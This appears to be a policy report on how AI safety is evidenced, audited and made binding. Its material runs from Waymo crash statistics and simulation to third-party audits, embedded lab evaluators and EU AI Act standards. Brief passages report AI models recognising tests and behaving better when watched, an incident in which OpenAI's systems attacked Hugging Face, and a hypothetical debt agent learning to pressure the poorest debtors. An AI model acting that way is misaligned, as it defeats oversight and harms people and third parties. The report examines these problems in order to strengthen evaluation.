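| Over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | About 1,020 | About 180 |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 |
| Deaths, at the 2013 national rate | About 3 | No separate figure |

Luck can't plausibly explain a gap between 1,020 and 180. But a fleet as dangerous as the average American driver would have about a 5% chance of covering this distance without a death, so even a record of no deaths would barely count as evidence of a lower death rate. Waymo says it doesn't have enough miles to draw statistical conclusions about deaths. The fall in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, but a rare kind of crash that is usually fatal might not have happened yet.

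An outside study supports the result for injuries. Companies must report scrapes that most drivers would ignore, so Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% below that of human drivers. IIHS, the insurers' research institute that carried out the study, reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

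The researchers' judgements were subjective, and the comparison uses only 64 Waymo crashes. They also had to use Waymo's own mileage figures, since no national rule requires companies to report mileage. But they dealt with unreported crashes by human drivers in a completely different way from Waymo and got nearly the same result for injuries.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) mentions two further limitations of the study. The cars did not use freeways, and they often drove empty, with nobody inside to injure. Waymo has a good answer to the second limitation, because its cars' airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbags inflated also fell by 82%. Waymo has driven too little on freeways to make a comparison there.

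A more basic problem is that the human baseline includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, whereas the UN benchmark is a competent and careful driver. Waymo compares its cars with an attentive, sober driver in other tests, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. To beat Waymo on injuries, careful drivers would need a crash rate below a fifth of the average. That seems unlikely, though these data can't rule it out.

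All of this evidence also arrived after the cars were on the road. Waymo says it uses its safety case, not the crash comparison, to decide whether a car is safe enough to release.

### Simulation as a substitute for miles

Most miles are uneventful, so a developer can save time by simulating only the dangerous moments. Suppose someone steps out from behind a parked van once every 100,000 miles, and the taxi avoids them in all 3,000 simulated encounters. By the 3/n rule, we can be 95% confident that the taxi would hit at most one such person in 1,000, or one per 100 million miles. The taxi would have to drive about 300 million miles on real streets to meet 3,000 such people.

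This assumes that the figure of one in 100,000 miles is right, that the simulated pedestrians behave like real ones, and that the simulator models the sensors and brakes accurately. If the real taxi would hit someone in 1% of these encounters but the simulator always shows it stopping, running another million simulations will make the company more confident in a wrong result. Repeating some of the encounters on a track can reveal such errors, which is why the rules on credibility matter.

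Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, which the miles driven so far can't yet provide. However, the simulations cover only crashes that human drivers had, and automated cars may fail in other ways. Teoh and colleagues describe a crash in which a driverless car from Waymo's former rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

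### Formal verification

Formal verification replaces trials with a mathematical proof. Engineers write a model of the system and a property that it must always have, and a computer checks that the property holds in every situation the model allows. For the taxi, the property might be that it can always stop within the stretch of road it can see is clear. At speed v, with reaction time t and braking rate b, it needs this much distance:

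> v × t + v²/(2b)

A taxi travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, needs 15 metres to stop, 5 while reacting and 10 while braking. A proof that the taxi never drives too fast to stop within the clear road ahead would cover every street in the model, including streets that no tester thought of.

If a wet road reduces the braking to 3 metres per second squared, the taxi needs about 22 metres to stop, and a proof that assumed dry roads no longer applies. The proof also assumes that the sensors correctly detect which stretches of road are clear. A pedestrian might step out from behind a van three metres ahead, so the engineers also have to assume something about where people can be hidden and how fast they move. Without such an assumption, they can prove the taxi safe only while it is parked.

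In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) wrote that it was not yet possible to turn written standards into formal specifications that a tool could check. Better software can help with the proofs, but someone still has to define "careful" mathematically. Fisher and colleagues also pointed out that certifiers may need to know why a system acted as it did. A car that speeds because it has misread the limit has a different fault from one that speeds up to avoid a crash.

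Proof works best for small pieces of ordinary software. The firm with the invoice agent could install a gate that blocks a third message to the same debtor in a week, and prove that no message can bypass it. The firm couldn't prove in the same way that the first two messages aren't threatening.

### Evidence about fairness and dignity

The 3/n rule applies to any failure that people can recognise and count, so it can help with fairness as well as safety. It often shows how little a developer knows about small groups. Suppose a skin cancer app finds all 20 melanomas in test images of patients with dark skin. The app could still be missing up to 14% of melanomas in such patients, even if its developer has tested it on thousands of other people. (The rule gives 15% here, as it is less exact for small samples.)

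Some unfair decisions cannot be counted directly. People can see when a taxi hits a cyclist, but an employer whose software rejects a good applicant never finds out how well that person would have done the job. Safety totals can also hide unfairness. Waymo's cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the human baseline, but this figure doesn't show whether they avoid wheelchair users as reliably as they avoid other pedestrians.

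Dignity is harder still to produce evidence for, because people disagree about what counts as a failure. The firm could ask a panel of people who have been in debt to read 1,000 of the agent's messages. If they find none humiliating, the 95% upper bound on the rate of humiliating messages is 0.3%. For an agent that sends 100,000 messages a month, that still allows 300 humiliating ones, or 600 if the panel notices only half of them. The bound holds only if the sampled messages are independent and typical, and they won't be typical if the agent recognises the test and behaves better than usual.

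No equivalent of a police database records how often human debt collectors are rude, so the firm would have to create its own human baseline. It could mix letters written by human collectors with the agent's, without telling the panel which were which. This would at least show whether the agent was worse than the people it replaced, although some of them may have been rude too, so matching them might not be good enough.

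A safety case is easier to adapt to a dignity requirement than statistical evidence is, because it can include interviews, complaints and expert opinion as well as counts. When used this way, it is also easier to pad with weak evidence. For example, a company might report that all its debtors' representatives approved the wording, but a critic would want to know who chose the representatives.

The UN regulations contain a requirement of this kind: automated cars must not unreasonably disrupt traffic. The United Kingdom's proposed guidance explains it mostly through examples. A car may, for instance, join a main road from a slip road even if other vehicles have to adjust their speed, because that is a normal part of driving. Such examples help assessors reach the same verdict, but they give little indication of how often a car may fail to meet the requirement.

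People also have to agree on whose harm matters before they can count failures. In May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the UN regulation's definition of "other road user". Other experts replied that the draft already listed animal behaviours that a car must handle, and some asked whether cars would have to respond to insects. They agreed to discuss the proposal again in July, after the vote on the regulations.

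## Having the evidence checked by outsiders

The company that makes the invoice agent writes its own safety case, chooses its own tests and earns money if the agent passes. If it also checks the result, it is doing a self-assessment. This is cheap, and the people doing it know the agent best. In a customer assessment, a bank considering buying the agent may send its own staff to examine it. The bank will be strict about anything that could embarrass it, but has less reason to worry about the debtors. In a third-party audit, a body independent of both the company and the bank examines the agent.

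Bisconti and Galisai describe the outside involvement that EU product law allows as ranging from internal control to full quality assurance with a third party. The AI Act lets makers check their own systems for most of the high-risk uses it lists, including hiring. Bisconti and Galisai want standards to require makers to supply a test environment in which outsiders can rerun the tests, and want laboratories to report how much results vary between runs. Without this, an auditor who gets a worse result than the maker can't tell whether the maker cheated or the model just answered differently in that run.

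### From accreditation to certificate

ISO publishes standards but doesn't certify anyone. A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, usually a private firm. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom or ANAB in the United States, checks that the certification body is competent and impartial, partly by watching it carry out real audits. Accreditation bodies also examine one another, so that buyers abroad will accept the certificates. Certification bodies without accreditation can sell certificates too, and a buyer who doesn't ask may not notice that the accreditation is missing.

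Suppose the invoice company wants a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard whose definition of risk caused the dispute in JTC 21. It first decides which products and offices the certificate will cover. It then adopts an AI policy, makes named people responsible for it and assesses the risks. The company must also separately assess how the AI system could affect individuals, including the debtors, and society. An annex lists 38 controls, on matters such as data quality and the reporting of concerns, and the company has to explain which ones it uses and why it leaves out the rest. Finally, the company audits itself, and its managers review the results.

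The certification body's auditors begin by reading the company's documents to see whether it is ready. They then return to interview staff and sample records, to check whether the company does what its documents describe. If the company has promised to review every complaint from a debtor, an auditor might pick ten complaints and ask to see the reviews. The company must correct any serious failure before it gets the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, with shorter annual audits in between.

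Fisher and colleagues call certification a legal assessment rather than a scientific one, and that describes this procedure well. The auditors will want to see that the company tested its agent and acted on the results. They don't have to read the agent's messages and decide whether those are threatening, and the standard sets no limit on threats.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. Those rules already forbid a firm to certify a system that it helped set up as a consultant in the previous two years. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires audit teams to understand AI and its risks, and regulates how much time they spend on an audit. This prevents certifiers from winning business by offering rushed audits or auditors who don't understand AI, but the client still chooses and pays the certifier.

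These two standards apply to an organisation and its certifier, while IEEE's certification programme assesses a particular AI system. IEEE presented the programme in 2021 as ECPAIS, a complement to IEEE 7000, and now runs it as IEEE CertifAIEd. A trained assessor compares the system with criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, and a certifier reviews the assessment before the system gets the mark. This is closer to what a debtor cares about, because the invoice company couldn't earn the mark through good management alone. But the assessor relies heavily on documents the company supplies, so the mark still doesn't measure behaviour the way a crash rate does.

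### The Gujarat experiment

In all these schemes, the company being examined normally picks its examiner. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested how much this matters. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting industrial plants to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in water and air, and reports to the regulator.

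Some auditors evidently weren't taking the measurements, even though the rules looked strict. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But auditors and people at the plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, when an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

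The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers put a random half of them under a new system for two years, assigning each plant an auditor at random and paying the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Other plants reported paying about 24,000 on average. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending in part on how well their readings matched these back-checks.

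To find out how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the researchers also back-checked some of the other plants without warning their auditors. In 29% of audits, the auditor falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than a suspiciously clean result. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to file such a report, a fall of 23 percentage points.

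Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them. Since the firms were the same, this is strong evidence that the incentives caused much of the dishonesty. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The drop came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

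The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, although other evidence in the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped on its own. Better auditors also can't help if a plant doesn't let them in, and about 30% of the plants in both groups filed no audit in the first year.

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. Back-checks rely on repeating a measurement, and only some of what AI auditors assess can be measured. Two competent engineers with the same instrument should get similar readings from the same chimney. Two auditors could also rerun a fairness test and compare results, if the standard named the measure. But they couldn't measure whether managers had reviewed the AI policy carefully enough. Back-checks would therefore be much easier to add to an audit of a system than to an audit under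 ISO/IEC 42001.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City began enforcing its law on hiring algorithms in July 2023. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor compare selection rates between sexes and ethnic groups, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. If the software selects 30% of men and 18% of women, the auditor reports a ratio of 0.6 for women. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a low one still complies. But people suing the employer for discrimination can use the published ratio as evidence, which gives employers a good reason to want the law not to apply to them.

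Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the audit reports and notices that a job applicant should be able to find. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit, but the rest were not necessarily breaking the law, which covers only software that replaces human discretion or substantially assists it. Employers decide for themselves whether their software does this, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or has nothing to audit.

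In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city department that enforces the law. The department relied mostly on complaints, but rejected applicants seldom know that software rejected them, and it had received only two complaints in two years. It had also checked 32 companies itself and found one apparent breach. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential breaches. The auditors were in effect back-checking the regulator, and the difference was even larger than in Gujarat.

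### Outside assessors inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how, since GPT-4, outside groups have tested early versions of its models before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that examining a nearly finished model comes too late. A model can do damage inside the company long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and its response to warning signs, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research points to an incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development than the stage outsiders usually test.

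METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tried a broader approach. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning.

Anthropic went further that October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and said that METR would publish its results. The company gave six METR staff equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their reports. It can, however, require them to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic's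 other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. The terms differ from Anthropic's and from one another:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, six weeks |
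| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and pre-approved employees | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Publication | METR publishes, with no veto | Two public reports | One public report, on released models only |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |

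OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI had set out in September included time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. That is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but a delay can also keep bad news from coming out until after a product launch.

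In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce acknowledges that its access is "not comparable" to an OpenAI employee's. OpenAI covers computing and other practical costs but does not otherwise pay Transluce. Transluce can ask for more access, and will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee also receives the full report without redactions.

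Apollo Research also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a restriction quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research treats this right to explain its own limits in public as essential.

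METR has more freedom in its OpenAI assessment because it can set its own priorities within the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Mowshowitz and Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, both conclude that these terms fall short of it. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Von Arx said that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet and that it expects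 to deepen its relationships with the assessors. The reply is partly fair, but Anthropic had no standard to follow either.

### What METR could and could not publish

Employee-like access doesn't guarantee that the public learns much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

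METR used its freedom to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR would probably have left that out if it only wanted to please Anthropic.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a building it shares with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to recuse itself. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

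The most serious objection is that the evaluators lack authority. Anthropic has compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. METR's disagreement over the threshold is evidence of honesty and embarrassed Anthropic somewhat, but METR can't make the company act on it. The social ties matter too, although almost everyone who understands these systems well has worked with people at the companies. Excluding them all might leave independent auditors who are easy to fool.

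*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for comparing such arrangements. The levels run from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At AAL-2, auditors see more of the company's inner workings and rely less on what it tells them.

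On this scale, Transluce's six weeks with a selected set of tests look like AAL-1. Apollo Research's four months go somewhat further because they also cover training and internal use, but restricted contact with employees makes it harder for Apollo to discover what OpenAI hasn't shown it. METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2. None of these arrangements approaches AAL-4, because in each the company decides how much access to give and could end it.

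Transluce's refusal of payment removes one of the incentives that corrupted the pollution audits in Gujarat. But the AI companies still choose their assessors, and an assessor who wants to be invited back next year has a reason to be lenient. The Gujarat experiment assigned auditors at random and had a second team repeat a fifth of their work. Neither is done when outsiders assess OpenAI.

### Whether certification rewards paperwork

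Critics object that management-system standards reward a company for describing good work. An organisation can write policies for the auditor, file the records and carry on as before. The invoice company could pass an ISO/IEC 42001 audit with a complaints procedure that is faultless on paper but that few debtors know how to use.

If certification produced only paperwork, certified organisations should perform no better than similar uncertified ones. No controlled study of ISO/IEC 42001 seems to exist yet, as the standard dates only from December 2023. The European quality management standard, EN 18286, is even newer, but older standards have a longer record.

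*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) used a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies to compare those that had adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, with similar companies that had not. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. They were also somewhat more likely to report no injuries, but there was no evidence that the total cost of injuries changed. The standard, which aims to satisfy customers, seems to have helped the businesses, but it is unclear whether it protected their workers.

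OHSAS 18001, a standard for worker safety, did better. It required employers to run a system for managing health and safety but set no maximum injury rate, so it is a fair test of the objection. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) used confidential American injury records to follow workplaces before and after certification. Safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification. After allowing for that, the paper estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%.

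This is a substantial effect for a process standard, and it counts against the strong version of the objection. It is less certain than the Gujarat result because the employers chose to be certified. A new manager who cared about safety might have both sought the certificate and fixed the machines, so the effect attributed to certification could be due to the manager.

Inspections offer firmer evidence, since California's safety regulator chose some workplaces at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar, eligible ones that weren't chosen. Inspection reduced injuries by 9.4% and their cost by 26%. The inspectors looked at the workplace itself and could impose penalties. The reduction in injuries was smaller than the one found for certification,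 but the studies covered different workplaces, and an inspection is a single visit while certification involves years of work, so the difference doesn't show that inspections work less well.

These findings carry over to AI only loosely. Factory managers who list their hazards mostly know what belongs on the list, and a guard on a saw works the same way every day. The invoice company may follow its procedures and still miss a form of pressure that the agent has found on its own. The customer who relies on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could ask that, as part of the audit, someone the company didn't choose also draw and read a random sample of the agent's real messages.

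## Making a standard binding

A customer can ask the invoice company for a random sample of its agent's messages, but the company can refuse. A voluntary standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 acquires force only when someone outside the standards body attaches a consequence to it. There are several ways to do this, and they make different people pay when a company falls short:

| Route | What gives the standard force | What a breach leads to | Who bears the cost |
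|---|---|---|---|
| Citation in law | Following it counts as meeting a legal duty | A fine, or an order to fix or withdraw the system | The maker, who pays the state |
| Procurement | A buyer writes it into the contract | Loss of the contract, sometimes damages | The supplier, who compensates the buyer |
| Liability | A court uses it to judge whether the maker took enough care | Compensation | The injured person until the case is won, then the maker |
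| Insurance | An insurer requires it or charges less to those who follow it | Higher premiums or a refused claim | The insurer at first, then the maker |
| Licensing | An authority refuses permission without it | No sales | The maker, and customers who wanted the product |

### Contracts, courts, insurers and licences

Buyers can make a standard binding through procurement, without a new law. A town council that uses the agent to collect local taxes could write the random sample into its contract. President Trump's July 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" requires federal contracts for language models to include principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor violated these principles, the vendor pays to remove the model. Procurement therefore enforces whatever values the buyer holds at the time, and it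 protects only the people that buyer deals with.

Courts can treat a standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done, but following common practice is not a complete defence. In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost the barges they were towing in a storm. With working radios, their crews would have received the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be less careful than it should be.

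The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured person shows that a product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, the court presumes that the product was defective. This could help a pedestrian hit by a driverless car. It would do little for a debtor humiliated by the invoice agent, because the directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised. It doesn't cover being turned down for a job by a biased hiring system.

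Insurers have long given companies reason to follow standards. Underwriters Laboratories began testing electrical equipment in Chicago in 1894 with money from insurers, who were paying for the fires. An inspector who works for the insurer has more reason to be strict than an auditor the maker chose. However, an insurer loses nothing from harms that nobody claims for, and it has little data for pricing disasters that have never happened.

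Licensing is the most forceful route, and the UN driving regulations work this way in countries that approve cars before sale. It is also the route where an authority's mistakes harm the public most directly. Pedestrians get hurt if the authority licenses a dangerous car or delays one that is safer than human drivers.

### Essential requirements and harmonised standards

The EU relies mostly on citing standards in law. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that the AI Act borrows its structure from European product-safety rules, unlike the EU's earlier laws on data and online platforms. Legislators write "essential requirements", which state the results a product must achieve or the hazards its maker must deal with, and leave the technical details to standards.

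Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk under the Act. Its maker has to meet essential requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act requires that people can effectively supervise the software, but someone still has to design the interface that recruiters use. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that a standard could require an interface that lets operators inspect the key variables behind a decision, override it, and record what they did.

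The European Commission first sends the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC a request that lists the legal provisions it wants standards to cover and sets a deadline. They may decline it. If they accept and JTC 21 produces a text that satisfies the law, the Commission cites that text in the EU's Official Journal.

Each harmonised standard contains an annex, known as the Z annex, that maps its clauses to articles of the law. Independent consultants appointed by the Commission check this mapping. If the annex links a clause requiring an override button to one paragraph on human oversight, the maker knows which duty the button helps to fulfil. If the annex only links the whole standard to the whole article, an authority can argue that the article requires more than a button. Bisconti and Galisai therefore want the mapping to be traceable clause by clause, and warn that a vague one weakens the standard's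 legal effect and makes lawsuits more likely.

That legal effect is the presumption of conformity. Under the European Union's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024), a system that conforms to a cited standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity. They can still do so, and if tests show that the hiring software keeps rejecting qualified women, its maker can't rely on the standard alone as a defence. A rejected applicant can also still sue under discrimination law.

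Makers can still show compliance in other ways. They can cite an international standard as supporting evidence, but Smith notes in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that this brings no presumption of conformity, so they need to document their reasoning more rigorously. Certain product-safety laws let makers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. When such a product contains high-risk AI, its maker can do so only by also following cited standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI. Otherwise, the maker has to pay for a third-party assessment.

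The Commission can adopt common specifications itself as a fallback for harmonised standards. The European Commission's *Article 41* allows this if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss its deadline, depart from it or pay too little attention to fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard on the subject and none expected within a reasonable period. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but they are harder to ignore, because a provider that doesn't follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. The Commission must repeal them once it cites a standard covering the same requirements.

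The second condition makes this fallback weaker than it looks, because standards bodies that are always a few months from finishing can miss repeated deadlines without triggering the fallback.

### Two missed deadlines

The Commission sent its first request in May 2023, before the AI Act became law, and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC warned of significant delays in September 2024, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that they missed the deadline. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the request on 23 June 2025. It described the subject as "technically complex and novel", asked for standards in ten areas and set a new deadline of 31 August, less than ten weeks later, which CEN and CENELEC also missed.

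The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Parliament and Council signed it on 8 July 2026, and it came into force on 27 July, six days before the first rules would have applied. Its preamble cites both the late standards and the member states' delay in setting up authorities to enforce the rules.

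The Commission had proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, and this was the better choice. Under the proposal, a committee with many industry members could have postponed industry's duties, within limits, by working slowly. There is no evidence that JTC 21 delayed on purpose, but legislators shouldn't reward delay. With fixed dates, companies must comply in December 2027 even if the standards are late again, in which case they will have to prove compliance without them.

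The postponement also lets more systems avoid the rules, which apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. Hiring software launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale unchanged without ever complying, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Software makers rarely go long without changing a product, so how many systems remain exempt will depend largely on what counts as a significant change.

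As of October 2026, all but one of the requested standards were still in development. CEN and CENELEC were aiming to finish by the end of the year, and the Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027.

### What EN 18286 requires

The standard CEN and CENELEC have finished is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, they adopted it on 12 July 2026, and its citation in the Official Journal on 14 October put it into effect.

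CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft that went out for public comment in October 2025, covers the provider's organisation. It requires the provider to identify which laws apply to its systems and write a strategy for complying with them. The provider must make people responsible for this and give them the resources and training they need. The provider also needs procedures for designing and testing systems, managing data, dealing with suppliers and controlling changes. After a sale, it must monitor the system, report serious incidents and correct failures.

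The draft's definition of risk follows the AI Act instead of ISO/IEC 42001, and also covers damage to property and the environment. The draft defines quality as fulfilling legal requirements, whereas ISO 9001 also includes what customers expect. The draft is less demanding about asking affected people for their views. Its annex on consulting them about fundamental rights is informative, meaning it gives guidance but imposes no requirements.

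EN 18286 gives the makers of the hiring software an agreed method for organising their work, but CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* overstates its effect in claiming that "This standard changes everything". The makers need a procedure for testing whether the software treats women fairly, but EN 18286 sets no limit on how many qualified women the software may reject. The draft standard on bias partly covers that question. Until the Commission cites that standard too, a company can have an exemplary quality management system and still have no presumption that its product complies.

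Even the legal effect of EN 18286 is slightly uncertain. Article 40 gives the presumption for the requirements on high-risk systems in Section 2 of the relevant chapter, but the duty to have a quality management system is in Section 3, among the obligations of providers. The 2026 regulation refers to a presumption for both sections, so legislators evidently expect it to cover Section 3, though they didn't say so in the original article.

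### General-purpose models and AI agents

Companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025. The Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 to help them comply. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the code as a tool for companies while outside bodies develop the technical standards. But the European Parliament notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested standards for these models.

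The Commission presents the code as comparable to a harmonised standard, but only a standard gives a company the presumption of conformity. A company that follows the code can use it to show compliance, but if the Commission isn't convinced, the company has to make its case without that presumption. The Commission also can't impose common specifications on these models under Article 41, because it must request a standard first.

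In daily practice the difference may be small, since the Commission both endorsed the code and enforces the rules for these models. It would look inconsistent if it fined a company for doing what the code recommends. The difference matters more if a case reaches court or a future Commission no longer supports the code. It matters less to a company that does not sign the code, such as Meta, which refused in 2025 but still has to obey the Act.

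When one company builds on another's model, as with the invoice agent, the model's developer is responsible for the model and the invoice company for the agent as a whole. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, point out that the Act has no legal category of "agent", so the duties depend on what the agent does and whom it affects. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk. An agent that only chases unpaid invoices isn't on the list of high-risk uses, but it would be if it also assessed individual customers' creditworthiness.

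Most of the standards in this chapter of European law would therefore not apply to an ordinary invoice agent. It would still have to make clear to debtors that they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission also considers the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities particularly relevant to agents. These bans might cover an agent that learned to put the most pressure on the poorest debtors, but they don't specify how many reminders it may send.

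Nannini and colleagues also conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider can't trace. If they are right, no standard can make such an agent compliant just by improving the provider's documentation.

### Voluntary standards and state laws in the United States

The American federal government has mostly left standards for agents to industry. In February 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the federal standards agency, launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* divides the work into three parts. The first is industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies. The second is open-source protocols that let agents work with one another and with other software. The third is research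 on agents' security and identity.

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes NIST's own contribution to the first pillar as meetings, studies of gaps in existing standards, and "voluntary guidelines". The work on identity could be valuable. If the invoice agent had to prove which company it was acting for, a debtor could tell it from a fraudster. But none of the pillars covers how the agent should treat the debtor once it has proved its identity. The initiative's stated aims are confident adoption, security, interoperability and American dominance in the technology, a narrower set of values than the EU's.

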